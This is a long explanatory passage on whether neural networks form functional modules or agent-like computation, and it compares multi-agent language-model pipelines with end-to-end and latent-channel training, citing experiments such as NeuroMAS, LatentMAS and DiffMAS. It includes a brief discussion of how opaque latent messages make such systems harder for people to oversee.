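# Can a single differentiable model learn modular, agent-like computation?

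## What would count as a module or an agent inside one network?

A neural network is modular to the degree that separate parts of it do separate jobs. Modularity has become a practical subject because engineers have two ways to build an AI system that plans, checks its work and acts. They can assemble a multi-agent pipeline, in which several models, or several calls to one model, take assigned roles and pass messages to one another. Or they can train a single network on the whole task without assigning roles, so that any division of labour has to arise in the network's parameters during training.

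People make three easily confused claims about what arises inside a single network: that it has parts with separate functions; that a part does something agent-like, such as comparing possible futures with a goal; and that the network contains several agents. Evidence for the first claim doesn't establish the second or third. A pocket calculator has separate circuits for adding and for driving the display, but we wouldn't call either one an agent.

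### Networks, gradients and the residual stream

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units, or neurons. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum to produce its activation. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with every input.

During training, the network produces an output for an example, and a formula measures the error. Calculus then gives, for each weight, the rate at which the error would change if that weight moved slightly. The list of these rates is called the gradient. The training algorithm moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error, then repeats with new examples. This requires a differentiable model, meaning one whose output changes smoothly with its parameters (the weights and any similar adjustable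 numbers).

End-to-end training applies the procedure to all parts of a system together to reduce one final error. Suppose a part f turns an image x into numbers and a part g turns those numbers into an answer, so the output is g(f(x)). By the chain rule, the effect of a weight in f on the error is a product of three factors: how the error depends on the answer, how the answer depends on the numbers from f, and how those numbers depend on the weight. Training therefore uses the same error to adjust both parts, and nobody has to specify what f should pass to g. But the procedure does not favor a clean division between f and g unless a designer adds a term for it to the error.

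Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token by a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes what passes through the stack as a residual stream. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the token's initial numbers and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer takes its input x from the stream, computes F(x) and adds it back, so x becomes x + F(x). Because all layers communicate through this one channel, a transformer's wiring diagram looks like the opposite of a modular system's.

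A transformer can still keep computations apart by using different subspaces of its residual stream. A subspace is a set of directions in activation space, which need not line up with individual neurons. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, while an attention head, the component that moves information from one token to another, works in a small subspace, often of 64 or 128 dimensions. Two heads that add their output to disjoint subspaces do not interact. Elhage and colleagues also pointed out that rotating the whole stream, together with every matrix that acts on it, would not change the model's behavior. The stream's individual coordinates therefore have no special meaning, and a search for modules that inspects them one at a time may miss modules that lie along other directions. But halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier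 layers hold about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so much of what they write to the stream presumably overlaps.

### Structure without function, and function without structure

*Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) distinguishes structural from functional modularity. A network is structurally modular to the degree that its units form groups with dense connections inside each group and few between groups. It is functionally modular to the degree that its parts perform specialised and distinct functions. Researchers usually measure structural modularity by Q, which compares the number of connections inside groups with the number expected if the same units were connected at random. For two equal groups that are fully connected inside and have a fraction p of the possible links between them, Q = (1 − p) / (2(1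 + p)). Q is therefore zero when all the possible links between the groups are present (p = 1) and one half when none are (p = 0).

Béna and Goodman built a minimal network that could be modular in one sense but not the other. It had two groups of 25 neurons, and each group received an image of one handwritten digit. The network had to return one of the digits if both were odd or both even, and the other digit otherwise. In principle, each group could recognise its own digit and send the other a single bit, odd or even. However, even with Q above 0.4, the groups specialised only weakly on all three of Béna and Goodman's measures, and specialisation rose sharply only as Q approached its ceiling.

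*Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021), an earlier version of the work, used groups of 100 neurons and found that a Q of 0.35 was compatible with little or no specialisation. By the formula, a Q of 0.35 means that about 18 per cent of the possible cross-links exist, or some 1,760 in each direction, although one bit would have been enough. Results from these toy networks don't establish how often structure and function diverge in large ones, but they do show that building separate compartments into a network doesn't guarantee separate functions.

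The reverse case, in which two functions are fully separate but share every neuron, needs only two neurons. Let a and b be the results of two unrelated computations, and let the neurons carry (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. Deleting either neuron damages both functions. But the sum of the two activations depends only on a, and their difference depends only on b, so removing the "sum" direction destroys a and leaves b intact.

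Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) make the same point for networks of any size in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*: a rotation can spread two independent computations over every neuron and still keep their subspaces separate. They also found examples of such separation in some recurrent networks they trained on a set of cognitive tasks. Removing groups of neurons failed to separate two tasks, but removing one subspace impaired the first task and largely spared the second, and removing another did the reverse, a pattern known as double dissociation.

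Structure and function can coincide. In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) trained small networks to steer through a grid while penalising long connections. The networks split into modules for movement along different axes, and the researchers confirmed what each module did by changing weights directly.

Since structure is such an unreliable guide, it makes sense to define a module by what it does. A module is a part of a network that can serve one function with little of the rest, and whose removal impairs mainly that function. Both criteria are matters of degree. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) likewise uses the term "functional specialisation" wherever a function consistently recruits only part of a system, and "modularity" where that specialisation is very pronounced.

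### Three meanings of "sparse"

Engineers who want modules often try to get them through sparsity, but the word refers to at least three properties.

In a weight-sparse network, most weights are exactly zero, so the corresponding connections are absent for every input. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained language models in which, at the extreme, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. At that level, a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs would have an average of one incoming connection per output unit, compared with 1,000 in an ordinary layer.

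Activation sparsity means that only a fraction of units are active on a given input. The models of Gao and colleagues also had a mild form of it, with about 1 in 4 activations nonzero. The active units can change from token to token, and a network can have sparse activations even if none of its weights are zero.

A mixture-of-experts model is sparse because it runs only a few of its many parallel sub-networks, called experts, for each token. A learned router chooses which ones. A model with 64 experts that uses two at a time would run about 3 per cent of its expert weights on any one token. Gao and colleagues still class mixture-of-experts models as weight-dense, because nearly all their stored weights are nonzero.

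The properties affect one another (the same researchers found that cutting weights also made residual-stream activations sparser), but none of them amounts to modularity. A network with few connections could still use each connection for several purposes, and an expert could contribute to every task. Whether either happens in practice is an empirical question.

### Ablation, probes and interventions

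The most direct experiment is ablation, which means switching off part of a network to see which abilities get worse. Setting a unit to zero, however, may put it in a state it rarely takes in normal use, and the rest of the network may then fail for reasons that have little to do with the unit's function. Gao and colleagues instead freeze each unit at its average activation over the training data, which removes its information about the current input but keeps it at its usual level.

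Researchers also use ablation to test whether a circuit, a small set of units and connections, is sufficient and necessary for a behaviour. It is sufficient if the behaviour survives when they ablate everything else, and necessary if the behaviour collapses when they ablate only the circuit. A single ablation is weaker evidence than it looks. Béna and Goodman cite neuroscience research that found single-lesion experiments can be insufficient for inferring causes, or even biased.

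A probe reads a network's activations without changing the network. For example, researchers might record activations on several thousand sentences, label each sentence by whether its subject is singular or plural, and train a simple classifier to recover the label from the activations. If the classifier succeeds on sentences outside its training set, the activations contain that information. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that probing flourished between 2016 and 2019 and produced a rich catalogue of what activations contain. They add that researchers still have to consider carefully what they can conclude from finding information there.

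Probe results need careful interpretation, partly because a probe can score well by memorising which words go with which label, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes. Researchers guard against this with control tasks that assign labels to words at random. If a probe does equally well on the random labels, its score is not evidence about the network. The risk is greater with more powerful probes, and *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, reports the concern that a complex probe will infer features the network does not use.

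The other, more basic reason is that a network can contain information it doesn't use, and no improvement to the probe changes this. Similarly, a speedometer accurately shows a car's speed, but removing it would not slow the car down.

To find out whether a network uses a piece of information, researchers need a causal intervention, which means changing an internal state and checking whether behaviour changes as their hypothesis predicts. They may delete the direction in activation space that a probe has found and measure how much performance drops. Or they may copy an activation from a run on one input into a run on another (activation patching) and check whether the output changes to reflect the copied activation.

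Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, used both probes and patching on a vision transformer trained to count squares and rectangles in simple images. The network has one token for each patch of the image and a summary token that collects evidence from the whole image. In the final layers, a probe could recover the total count from a single object's token with more than 90 per cent accuracy, but replacing object tokens with tokens from an image with a different count did not change the network's answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly, but moving one object's token from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the answer from one to two.

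The late-layer result is partly a consequence of design. In a standard vision transformer, the classifier takes only the summary token as input, so after the last layer no path leads from an object token to the answer. A probe cannot detect this. The middle-layer result is harder to explain. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that the network is still gathering traces of the count from the object tokens. They also caution that patching shows that a state influences the output, but not what the state carries. One small network and 20 pairs of images are enough to prove that the presence of information and its use can differ, but not to show how often this happens in language models.

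### A graded test for agent-like computation

A module need not be agent-like. The module that handles sideways movement in one of Soligo's grid networks, for example, might be no more than a reflex. A computation is agent-like if it represents a goal and possible future outcomes and uses them to choose actions. Researchers have no agreed standard for judging this, so the following five conditions are a working test. They allow for partial answers because a yes-or-no verdict would hide most of what is interesting.

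1. The network represents a goal. Some internal state stands for the result towards which the system steers, and editing that state redirects its behaviour.
2. The network represents future outcomes. Internal states encode what would follow from actions that the system has not yet taken.
3. It chooses by them. When researchers alter a represented outcome, the choice of action changes to match.
4. The process persists over steps. A goal or plan from one moment still shapes what happens several steps later.
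5. The process is separable from the rest. It sits in a module that researchers can remove without wrecking other abilities, or run with little else.

A computation is agent-like if it has a goal, represents future outcomes and uses them to choose. If it also persists over time, it is closer to what people ordinarily mean by an agent. We can attribute the computation to one part of the network, rather than to the whole, only if that part is separable from the rest. A probe can help show that the network represents future outcomes, but only an intervention can show that it uses them to choose.

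An ordinary thermostat meets three of the five conditions but lacks the most important one, choosing actions by their predicted outcomes. Its setting represents a goal in a thin sense, since turning the dial from 18 to 21 degrees changes the temperature it brings about. The setting also persists, and the device is a separate box on the wall. But the thermostat only compares the present temperature with the setting and closes a switch. It doesn't represent how warm the room will be in an hour with the heating on or off, so it has no outcomes to choose between. A newer model would meet this condition if it simulated how the house cools overnight and started the boiler at the time that gives the best result by morning.

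A classical chess program meets these conditions much better. It lists its legal moves, the replies to each and so on to some depth, then scores the final positions, with checkmate as the best possible result. It then works backwards, assuming that each side picks what is best for itself. Suppose move A allows replies that lead to scores of +3 and −5, and move B allows replies that lead to +1 and 0. The opponent would choose the reply that is worst for the program, so A is worth −5, B is worth 0, and the program plays B. If someone changes the −5 to +2 in the program's memory, A becomes worth +2 and the program plays A. The program therefore has a goal and makes choices that depend on future outcomes, and its search routine is a distinct piece of code. It may not meet the persistence condition, because many programs start a new search every turn and keep little beyond the position and some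 stored results.

The program doesn't have to be conscious, or competent at anything but chess, to meet this test. Playing well isn't enough, because a network might choose the same move B for its resemblance to good moves in similar positions from its training data, without representing the opponent's reply. We can check how the chess program chooses a move by reading its source code, but a trained network has only weights and activations to examine, so the argument has to rely on interventions.

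### When several agents amount to one

Even when a system passes the test and its parts are easy to see, it can be hard to say how many agents it contains. In *What makes multi-agent LLM systems multi-agent?*, the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg (2024) argued that many systems of large language models (LLMs) called "multi-agent" are single agents with a modular design. His example is a system that teaches the user about a topic. A retrieval agent fetches documents, a relevance agent filters them and a summarisation agent writes the summary. If these three are renamed "tools" and one agent calls them, the system does the same thing with the same expressive power, so the number of agents is a matter of notation.

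Goldberg rejects each of the usual reasons for counting more than one agent. Separate roles, prompts and sets of tools are forms of modularity or specialisation. Using different underlying models does not imply several agents, since one agent can call several models. A single agent can also run tasks in parallel, and a system that pools several opinions is an ensemble, for which a theory already exists.

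Goldberg does require an agent to have private state that lasts from one call to the next and affects what the agent does. In his example of a coder and a verifier, a verifier that starts afresh each time and sees only the current code is a function that the coder calls. The system has two agents if the verifier keeps its own earlier comments, perhaps with notes from an analysis that the coder never sees, and takes them into account in the next round. This holds even if both are copies of the same model. If the state lasts but every part can see it, Goldberg counts one agent, and he thinks this may be the stronger design because each part can draw on the whole history. He also describes a more demanding arrangement, in which agents run asynchronously and can receive, ignore or refuse messages while they are busy.

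The criterion is not sharp, because a programmer can imitate lasting state with a function that returns its state and receives it again at the next call. Goldberg admits this in a footnote and asks the reader to treat it as a cheat. The position paper *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-agent Mark* (2025), by Michael Wooldridge, Philip Torr and others, applies different criteria. It criticizes many such systems for lacking autonomy, social interaction and structured environments, none of which follows from private memory. Still, one can check Goldberg's test by looking at what each part stores and which parts can read it.

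Goldberg's sense of "agent" needs some adapting to apply inside one network. Every later layer of a transformer can read the residual stream, so a private state there could only be a subspace that other parts do not in fact use. The weights stay fixed while the model runs, so a lasting state would have to be activations kept from earlier tokens, or the text itself, which is open to every part. A network with two agents in Goldberg's sense would therefore need two processes that each represent a goal, choose by future outcomes, and have a lasting state that the other does not use. A planner that alternates between two goals would not qualify, nor would a planner with a separate module for checking its plans.

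## How does a pipeline of separate models differ from a system trained end to end?

In a multi-agent pipeline, the division of labour is easy to see because an engineer chose it, but it is harder to tell how well the parts suit one another. That fit depends on how the engineer obtained the parts.

Engineers can train each component on its own error and then connect the components. For example, a speech system may join a model that turns text into a compressed code for sound with another that turns the code into audio. Separately trained networks can also become the experts in one mixture-of-experts model. Engineers can instead freeze a single language model and prompt it to play several roles, or train all the components jointly on the final result.

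Most language-model pipelines use a frozen model with different role prompts. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of communication between language models, describes the standard design as several specialised agents, each typically a separate model call with its own role prompt. A planner and a coder in such a system may use the same weights and differ only in the text they receive. Nobody has trained the planner to write plans that this coder handles well.

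### A two-stage example

A small example shows what joint training can change. Suppose the first of two stages receives two independent inputs, a and b, with mean zero and variances of 4 and 1. It can send the second stage only one number, m = w₁a + w₂b. The second stage multiplies m by v to estimate b, and the error is the average squared difference between vm and b.

Suppose an engineer trains the first stage alone to preserve as much of its input as possible. It should then send a, the input that varies more, because losing b gives a reconstruction error of only 1, compared with 4 for losing a. But a contains no information about b, so the second stage's best output is always zero, which leaves a final error of 1. Joint training can instead find w₁ = 0, w₂ = 1 and v = 1, so that the first stage sends b and the final error is 0.

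Each stage of the separately trained system does its own job as well as possible, but the system fails because the engineer chose an intermediate objective that has little to do with the final one.

Joint training doesn't automatically repair this. Because a and b are independent, the final error is

L = 4v²w₁² + (1 − vw₂)²

and its derivatives are

- ∂L/∂w₁ = 8v²w₁
- ∂L/∂w₂ = −2v(1 − vw₂)
- ∂L/∂v = 8vw₁² − 2w₂(1 − vw₂)

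At the separately trained solution (w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0, v = 0), all three derivatives are zero, so gradient descent that starts exactly there never moves. The solution is not a minimum, however, because raising v to 0.1 increases the error to 1.04, but raising w₂ to 0.4 as well reduces it to about 0.96. A point where the gradient is zero but the error rises in some directions and falls in others is called a saddle point. Sending some of b does not reduce the error while the second stage doesn't use the message, and using the message does not reduce it while the message contains only a. In practice, the randomness of small training batches would usually push the system off the saddle, although progress near it can be slow.

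### Why sampled text blocks the gradient

The channel in the example is latent because m is a continuous number. Most language-model pipelines instead use a text channel, where the sender computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, samples one, and repeats until the message is complete.

The probabilities change smoothly with the sender's weights, but the sampled words don't. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.60, and the computer picks "yes" if a random number between 0 and 1 is below 0.60. If the number is 0.37, raising the probability to 0.61 changes nothing, because the message is still "yes". The word changes only when the probability crosses the number drawn, and it changes abruptly. The derivative of the message with respect to the weights is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. Since the chain rule multiplies by this derivative, the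 sender gets no usable gradient.

The average reward, however, does change smoothly. Let π(y) be the probability that a model with parameters θ writes message y, and let r(y) be the reward that follows. The average reward is J = Σ π(y) r(y), where the sum runs over all possible messages. Only π depends on θ, so

∇J = Σ r(y) ∇π(y)

Because ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇log π(y), we can rewrite this as

∇J = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇log π(y) = E[r(y) ∇log π(y)]

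This is the score-function gradient, and the training method that uses it is called REINFORCE. The last expression is an average over messages the model writes, so a program can estimate it by sampling. The program samples a message, observes the reward and makes that message more likely in proportion to the reward. In a pipeline, the probability of a whole exchange is the product of the probabilities of its messages, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum. Each model's update therefore needs only the final reward and the probability of its own message, and no gradient has to cross the channel.

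The estimate is right on average but noisy. Suppose "yes" earns a reward of 1 and "no" earns 0.9, and a single parameter sets the probability of "yes" through the logistic function, a smooth S-shaped curve. If the probability is 0.5, the true gradient is 0.5 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.025. A single sample gives an estimate of 0.5 if the model writes "yes" and −0.45 if it writes "no". Both estimates are about 20 times too large in magnitude, and the second has the wrong sign.

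Subtracting a baseline from the reward reduces the noise. It does not bias the estimate, because probabilities sum to 1, which makes the average of ∇log π(y) zero. With a baseline of 0.95, both samples in the example give exactly 0.025.

In a real pipeline, the reward also depends on what the other models wrote, so the first model is penalized for a good message whenever the last model makes a mistake. The feedback is also much coarser than in backpropagation, the usual procedure for computing gradients by the chain rule. Backpropagation through a state of 4,096 numbers gives a separate derivative for each one, whereas a 200-token message gets a single reward.

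A system that samples discrete messages can sometimes still be trained end to end. *Learning what to say and how precisely* (Kapoor, Bhisikar and colleagues, 2025) extends a method for doing this, although in reinforcement learning with limited bandwidth rather than in pipelines of language models.

### Training a pipeline without assigned roles

*NeuroMAS* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used the score-function gradient to train a whole pipeline whose nodes had no assigned roles, such as planner or critic. Each node is one call to a language model, and its prompt contains the question, any messages from the previous layer and the node's position in the network. All nodes use the same frozen model, but each has its own adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to that model. After the last node answers, every node receives the same reward, 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.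 Any division of labour has to arise because it helps to earn that reward.

The smallest version, NeuroMAS-3, is a chain of three calls. In the main experiments, the frozen model was Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model with 0.6 billion parameters. Lu and colleagues compared NeuroMAS-3 with a single copy of the model that they trained by the same method, giving it one larger adapter so that both systems had 6.9 million trainable parameters. They also tested MALT, a trained three-call pipeline in which the models have fixed roles as generator, verifier and refiner. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

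| Test | Single trained model | MALT | NeuroMAS-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 46.0 | 53.5 | 56.5 |
| Navigate (following directions) | 42.0 | 43.0 | 45.5 |
| Abstract algebra | 29.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 |
| College physics | 24.5 | 31.4 | 44.1 |
| Professional medicine | 43.0 | 38.0 | 48.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 17.7 | 29.3 | 30.5 |

NeuroMAS-3 and the single model have the same number of trainable parameters, so extra parameters can't explain NeuroMAS-3's advantage. But each call could produce up to 200 tokens, so NeuroMAS-3 could write three times as much. When Lu and colleagues let the single model answer the algebra questions three times and take a majority vote, its score rose to 37.0, only two points behind NeuroMAS-3. The benefit of leaving roles unassigned varies by subject. MALT, which uses fixed roles, achieved most of the same gain on science and programming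 but fell well short on physics and medicine.

The low scores are another reason for caution. The single trained model did no better than guessing on the physics questions, which have four options each. Lu and colleagues also ran a test with a stronger 7-billion-parameter model on 33 problems from a mathematics competition. NeuroMAS-3 solved five (15.2 per cent) and the single trained model solved three (9.1 per cent).

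Larger systems were harder to train from scratch. On Navigate, three nodes scored 45.5, five scored 41.0 and seven scored 40.5. Lu and colleagues then trained the three-node version, copied its adapters into a larger one and continued training. This raised the scores to 48.0 with five nodes and 51.0 with seven. The pattern is consistent with noise in the shared reward being the problem, since every extra node adds randomness between a given message and the reward. Starting with a small system lets most of the early learning happen while there are few nodes.

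A further experiment suggests the copied adapters help mainly as a better starting point. When Lu and colleagues put them into the wrong layers of the five-node system, it still scored 46.0 or 47.5, depending on the placement. The nodes therefore didn't depend much on the message conventions learned in the smaller system.

However, Navigate is a poor test of these ideas. Its questions have yes-or-no answers, so random guessing would score about 50 per cent, and the best system barely exceeded that. Five of the seven untrained methods scored exactly 40.5 per cent, as they would if each gave the same answer to every question. On ARC-Challenge, accuracy fell as the system grew, from 56.5 per cent with three nodes to 54.0 with five and 53.5 with seven.

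Lu and colleagues also tested whether the nodes had specialised by measuring how much each adapter changed the frozen model's predictions on inputs meant for different layers. An adapter from the first layer had about 40 times as much effect on first-layer inputs as on second-layer inputs. But it had trained only on first-layer prompts, so it may have adapted to their format without learning a distinct function.

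Their example exchanges are ambiguous for a similar reason. In one, the nodes must find the total mass when a student mixes 25 grams of salt into 1,000 grams of water. Both first-layer nodes answered 975 grams, and both second-layer nodes gave the correct answer, 1,025. Lu and colleagues describe this as correction, but every node sees the original question, so the second layer may simply have solved the problem again. Researchers could test this by changing the first-layer messages, keeping the question the same, and checking whether the second layer's answers change.

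Lu and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for dividing a model in this way. They consider tasks that split into a fixed number of simpler parts. With q trainable parameters, the best modular system's error shrinks at least as fast as q^(−1/a), while a single model's error shrinks no faster than q^(−1/b). If a = 2, b = 4 and we ignore constant factors, 10,000 parameters give an error of 0.01 for the modular system and 0.1 for the single model. The modular system's advantage depends on b being larger than a, which the argument assumes rather than proves. They acknowledge that the advantage may vanish if a single model learns the same decomposition internally.

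### Passing internal states instead of words

A latent channel removes the sampling step. The sender passes its continuous internal states to the receiver, which computes with them directly, so gradients can flow from the receiver back to the sender.

Such a channel can also hold more information. Liu estimates that one token carries at most about 15 to 17 bits, while the internal state for one token has a raw capacity of more than 40,000 bits. This comparison overstates the advantage of latent channels, because a text message can contain many tokens and most of an internal state's capacity may not be useful to the receiver.

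In *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) built a latent pipeline without training anything. Their system, LatentMAS, prompts a frozen model to act in turn as planner, critic, refiner and solver. The first three produce no text. Normally, a language model converts its last-layer state into a token and reads that token as its next input. In LatentMAS, a fixed matrix maps the state into the range of ordinary inputs, and the model reads the result as its next input.

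After up to 80 such steps, the next agent receives the key-value cache, which stores the internal states that attention heads use to look back at earlier tokens. The solver is the only agent that writes text.

Zou and colleagues tested LatentMAS on AIME24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, using the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B. A single model scored 50.0 per cent, a text pipeline 53.3 and LatentMAS 56.7, a difference of one problem at each step. LatentMAS had a much clearer advantage over the text pipeline in efficiency, producing about 9,000 tokens rather than 39,000 and taking a quarter of the time. It was still slower than the single model, taking 688 seconds compared with 421.

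Gradients could pass through this channel, but LatentMAS doesn't use them. The solver has to work from states that the model was never trained to receive as messages, and this can go badly wrong. In *Learning to Communicate*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran LatentMAS on an AIME24 problem about rectangular boxes. The solver started working on a tetrahedron instead and eventually produced gibberish.

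### How much did training the latent channel add?

Yu and colleagues tried to solve this problem by training the pipeline. Their system, DiffMAS, uses the same four roles and also passes messages through the key-value cache. They trained a small adapter to make the correct final answer more likely. For the mathematical and scientific tests, they trained it on 210 mathematics problems. With Qwen3-8B, they report that DiffMAS scored 76.7 per cent on AIME24, compared with 50.0 per cent for a single model, or 23 problems instead of 15.

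The single model had no fine-tuning, so this comparison combines the effect of training with the effect of the pipeline. Yu and colleagues provide a better control, a text pipeline fine-tuned on the same data, which also scored 76.7 per cent on AIME24. The eight-problem gain is therefore no evidence that a latent channel works better than text. DiffMAS scored higher than the text pipeline on the following year's competition, AIME25, by 56.7 to 50.0 per cent (two problems in 30), and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, by 60.1 to 53.5. The GPQA-Diamond result is the stronger evidence for the latent channel because the difference is about 13 questions out of 198. Yu and colleagues report no score for a single model with the same fine-tuning, so we can't tell how much of the improvement required a pipeline.

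The untrained baselines may also have had a lower limit on answer length than DiffMAS. For both baselines, the single model and LatentMAS, Yu and colleagues report the same Qwen3-8B scores as Zou and colleagues on AIME24, AIME25 and GPQA-Diamond. But the stated limit on AIME answers was 20,000 tokens in Zou and colleagues' earlier experiments and 32,768 in the later ones. Yu and colleagues write that all their methods used the same settings. If they took these scores from the earlier paper, though, DiffMAS was allowed much longer AIME answers than its baselines. This could matter because the single model averaged almost 13,000 tokens in Zou and colleagues' AIME24 runs, and some of its answers may have hit the limit.

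Results on 30 problems also fluctuate. When Yu and colleagues varied the number of latent steps, they obtained 76.7 per cent with 10 steps (their headline result), 63.3 with 40, 73.3 with 100 and 66.7 with 150. They attribute the decline after 10 steps to redundant or noisy information, but the recovery at 100 suggests that some of the variation is due to chance.

The training was also very brief. Yu and colleagues went through the 210 problems once and accumulated gradients over 64 small batches before each update. Taken literally, this allows at most four updates, which might help a model tolerate an unfamiliar kind of input but are probably too few for the agents to develop an elaborate code.

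It is unclear whether all the agents were trained. In their main text and training details, Yu and colleagues state that gradients pass through every stage, so that early agents learn what to put into the cache and later agents learn how to use it. But in the caption of their overview figure, they write that the earlier agents build the cache without gradient updates and that training changes only the final agent's adapter.

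End-to-end training would carry the gradient back through the cache to the early agents' parameters. In the caption's procedure, the gradient calculation stops at the cache, and the final agent learns to make better use of whatever it receives. In the two-stage example, training would adjust v while the first stage continued to send a, so the error would stay at 1.

The two descriptions might be easier to reconcile if the agents, which all run on the same underlying model, also share an adapter. An update for the solver would then change the planner too, but only as a side effect, because the update would not be based on how the planner's output affected the answer. The obvious test is to compare a version of DiffMAS trained with gradients blocked at the cache with one trained with gradients passing through it.

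In Yu and colleagues' closest control, each agent builds its part of the cache independently, and the system joins the parts afterwards. This version scored 60.0 per cent on AIME24, which suggests that building one continuous cache helps, but doesn't show where the gradients went.

The early agents contributed little. When Yu and colleagues replaced the latent steps of both the planner and the critic with zeros during training, accuracy on AIME24 fell from 76.7 to 70.0 per cent, a difference of two problems.

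### Readable interfaces and joint training

Joint training can also produce stages that don't work with those from other systems, as the two-stage example shows. The settings w₂ = 1 and v = 1 solve the task perfectly, and so do w₂ = 2 and v = ½ (with w₁ = 0 in both cases). But if the first stage from the second solution is connected to the second stage from the first, the output is 2b and the error is 1, no better than answering zero every time. The combination fails because the two solutions use different scales for the message between stages.

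Engineers can avoid this by agreeing on the message in advance. If the specification requires the first stage to send exactly b, they can test each stage alone, replace either one, and still reach an error of 0. But someone has to know beforehand that the second stage needs b. Joint training is most useful when nobody knows what the message should contain.

When models exchange text, engineers get much of the convenience of an agreed specification. They can replace the model that writes the plans with a newer one, test it on plans alone, and read the messages to find where a failure began. Liu notes that latent messages are opaque to people, depend on the models' architecture, and are harder to inspect and secure. He recommends text where people need to oversee the system or different organisations' systems need to work together. He recommends latent channels for intermediate messages between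 closely linked agents when speed matters. Zou and colleagues added a debugging mode that converts latent steps into text. This might recover some readability, but the text may leave out information that the next agent uses.

Keeping a text channel does not guarantee meaningful messages either. NeuroMAS trains its nodes only on the final reward, which doesn't require a message to mean the same thing to the next node as it would to us. In the example about salt water, the first-layer messages list all four possible answers before giving a wrong one. It isn't obvious from the words that the second layer made any use of this.

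In 2023, people commenting on the forum post *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* disagreed about whether AI agents will continue to work in readable steps. The post's main claim was that publishing information about what language-model agents can do reduces the risks from powerful AI. Its author pictured these agents as assemblies of parts, where people can understand both the tasks the parts solve and the interfaces they communicate through.

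One critic expected developers to train agents end to end in complicated environments instead, because this would be the fastest way to make them capable. The critic argued that training with human feedback already favoured short answers, which pushed models to do more of their planning internally. The critic also doubted that splitting a task among several model calls improved results more than good prompting could. Another commenter cited Voyager, a system that plays Minecraft, as a counterexample, because its designers had shown by ablation that its separate components mattered. This commenter wrote that end-to-end training might eventually do better but is expensive, so hand-built systems may be the first to do many tasks passably well.

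The author agreed that models would eventually answer any given question without intermediate steps, but expected step-by-step work to remain valuable for harder questions. The author gave a 50 per cent chance that dividing a task among calls with limited context would help about as much as letting a model reason in text. The author expected that even models trained with end-to-end reinforcement learning would still use steps that at least looked comprehensible.

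Both sides have since been partly right. Developers trained reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 by reinforcement learning on final answers, much as the critic expected, and these models write out long chains of intermediate steps, as the author expected. Latent pipelines such as LatentMAS and DiffMAS don't fit either prediction. They still have planner, critic and refiner agents with instructions in plain English, but we can no longer read what the agents pass to one another.

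## Do several agents outperform one model given the same resources?

A pipeline of agents usually calls a model several times where a single agent would call it once, so a better score may come from the extra computation rather than the division of labour. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, has claimed that in the limit there is "zero alpha for multiple agents over one agent ..." ("alpha" is investors' term for a return above the market's). He accepted that several agents can beat one by using more compute, but he regarded the framework around them as an awkward attempt to write by hand what training could build better into one agent. He was applying the Bitter Lesson, the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that general methods that exploit more computation tend to overtake systems built on human designs.

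A commentator who quoted Yudkowsky replied that "a lot of things true at the limit are false in practice", and that this claim is one of them. But the commentator agreed that the better the agents are relative to the task, the more unified the system should be.

With unlimited memory and time, one agent could plausibly match several by doing each one's work in turn, although it might take longer. Real models have limited resources and don't make full use of what they read, and either limitation could make dividing the work among several agents worthwhile.

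### What a message can lose

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to do at least as well. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent can read (including its own earlier reasoning), and M the messages that agents in a pipeline compute from C. The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, states that

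I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I(Y; X) measures how many bits of information X gives about Y. Processing C can discard information about the answer but cannot add any.

Suppose the answer is one of four equally likely towns and the context identifies which one, so the context carries two bits of information about the answer. If the first agent reports only that the town is in the north, where two of the four lie, its message carries one bit, and the next agent has to guess between two towns. A single agent with the whole context could always write the same message to itself and then follow the next agent's rule, so its lowest achievable error rate can't be higher than that of the two agents.

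The argument assumes ideal readers that use their context perfectly. A real model may overlook a fact in a long document that a good summary would have included. The argument also assumes that the second agent sees only the message, but in many pipelines, including NeuroMAS, every agent also receives the original question. An agent that has all of C as well as M has lost no information, and the inequality then implies that ideal systems would tie. The inequality also doesn't include a token budget, so only experiments can show which arrangement uses a given budget better.

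### Equal thinking budgets

Tran and Kiela tested this on questions that require several linked facts, taken from the FRAMES test and the four-step portion of the MuSiQue test. They used four models: Qwen3-30B-A3B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every system had the same cap on thinking tokens, which are the tokens a model uses for intermediate reasoning, excluding prompts and final answers.

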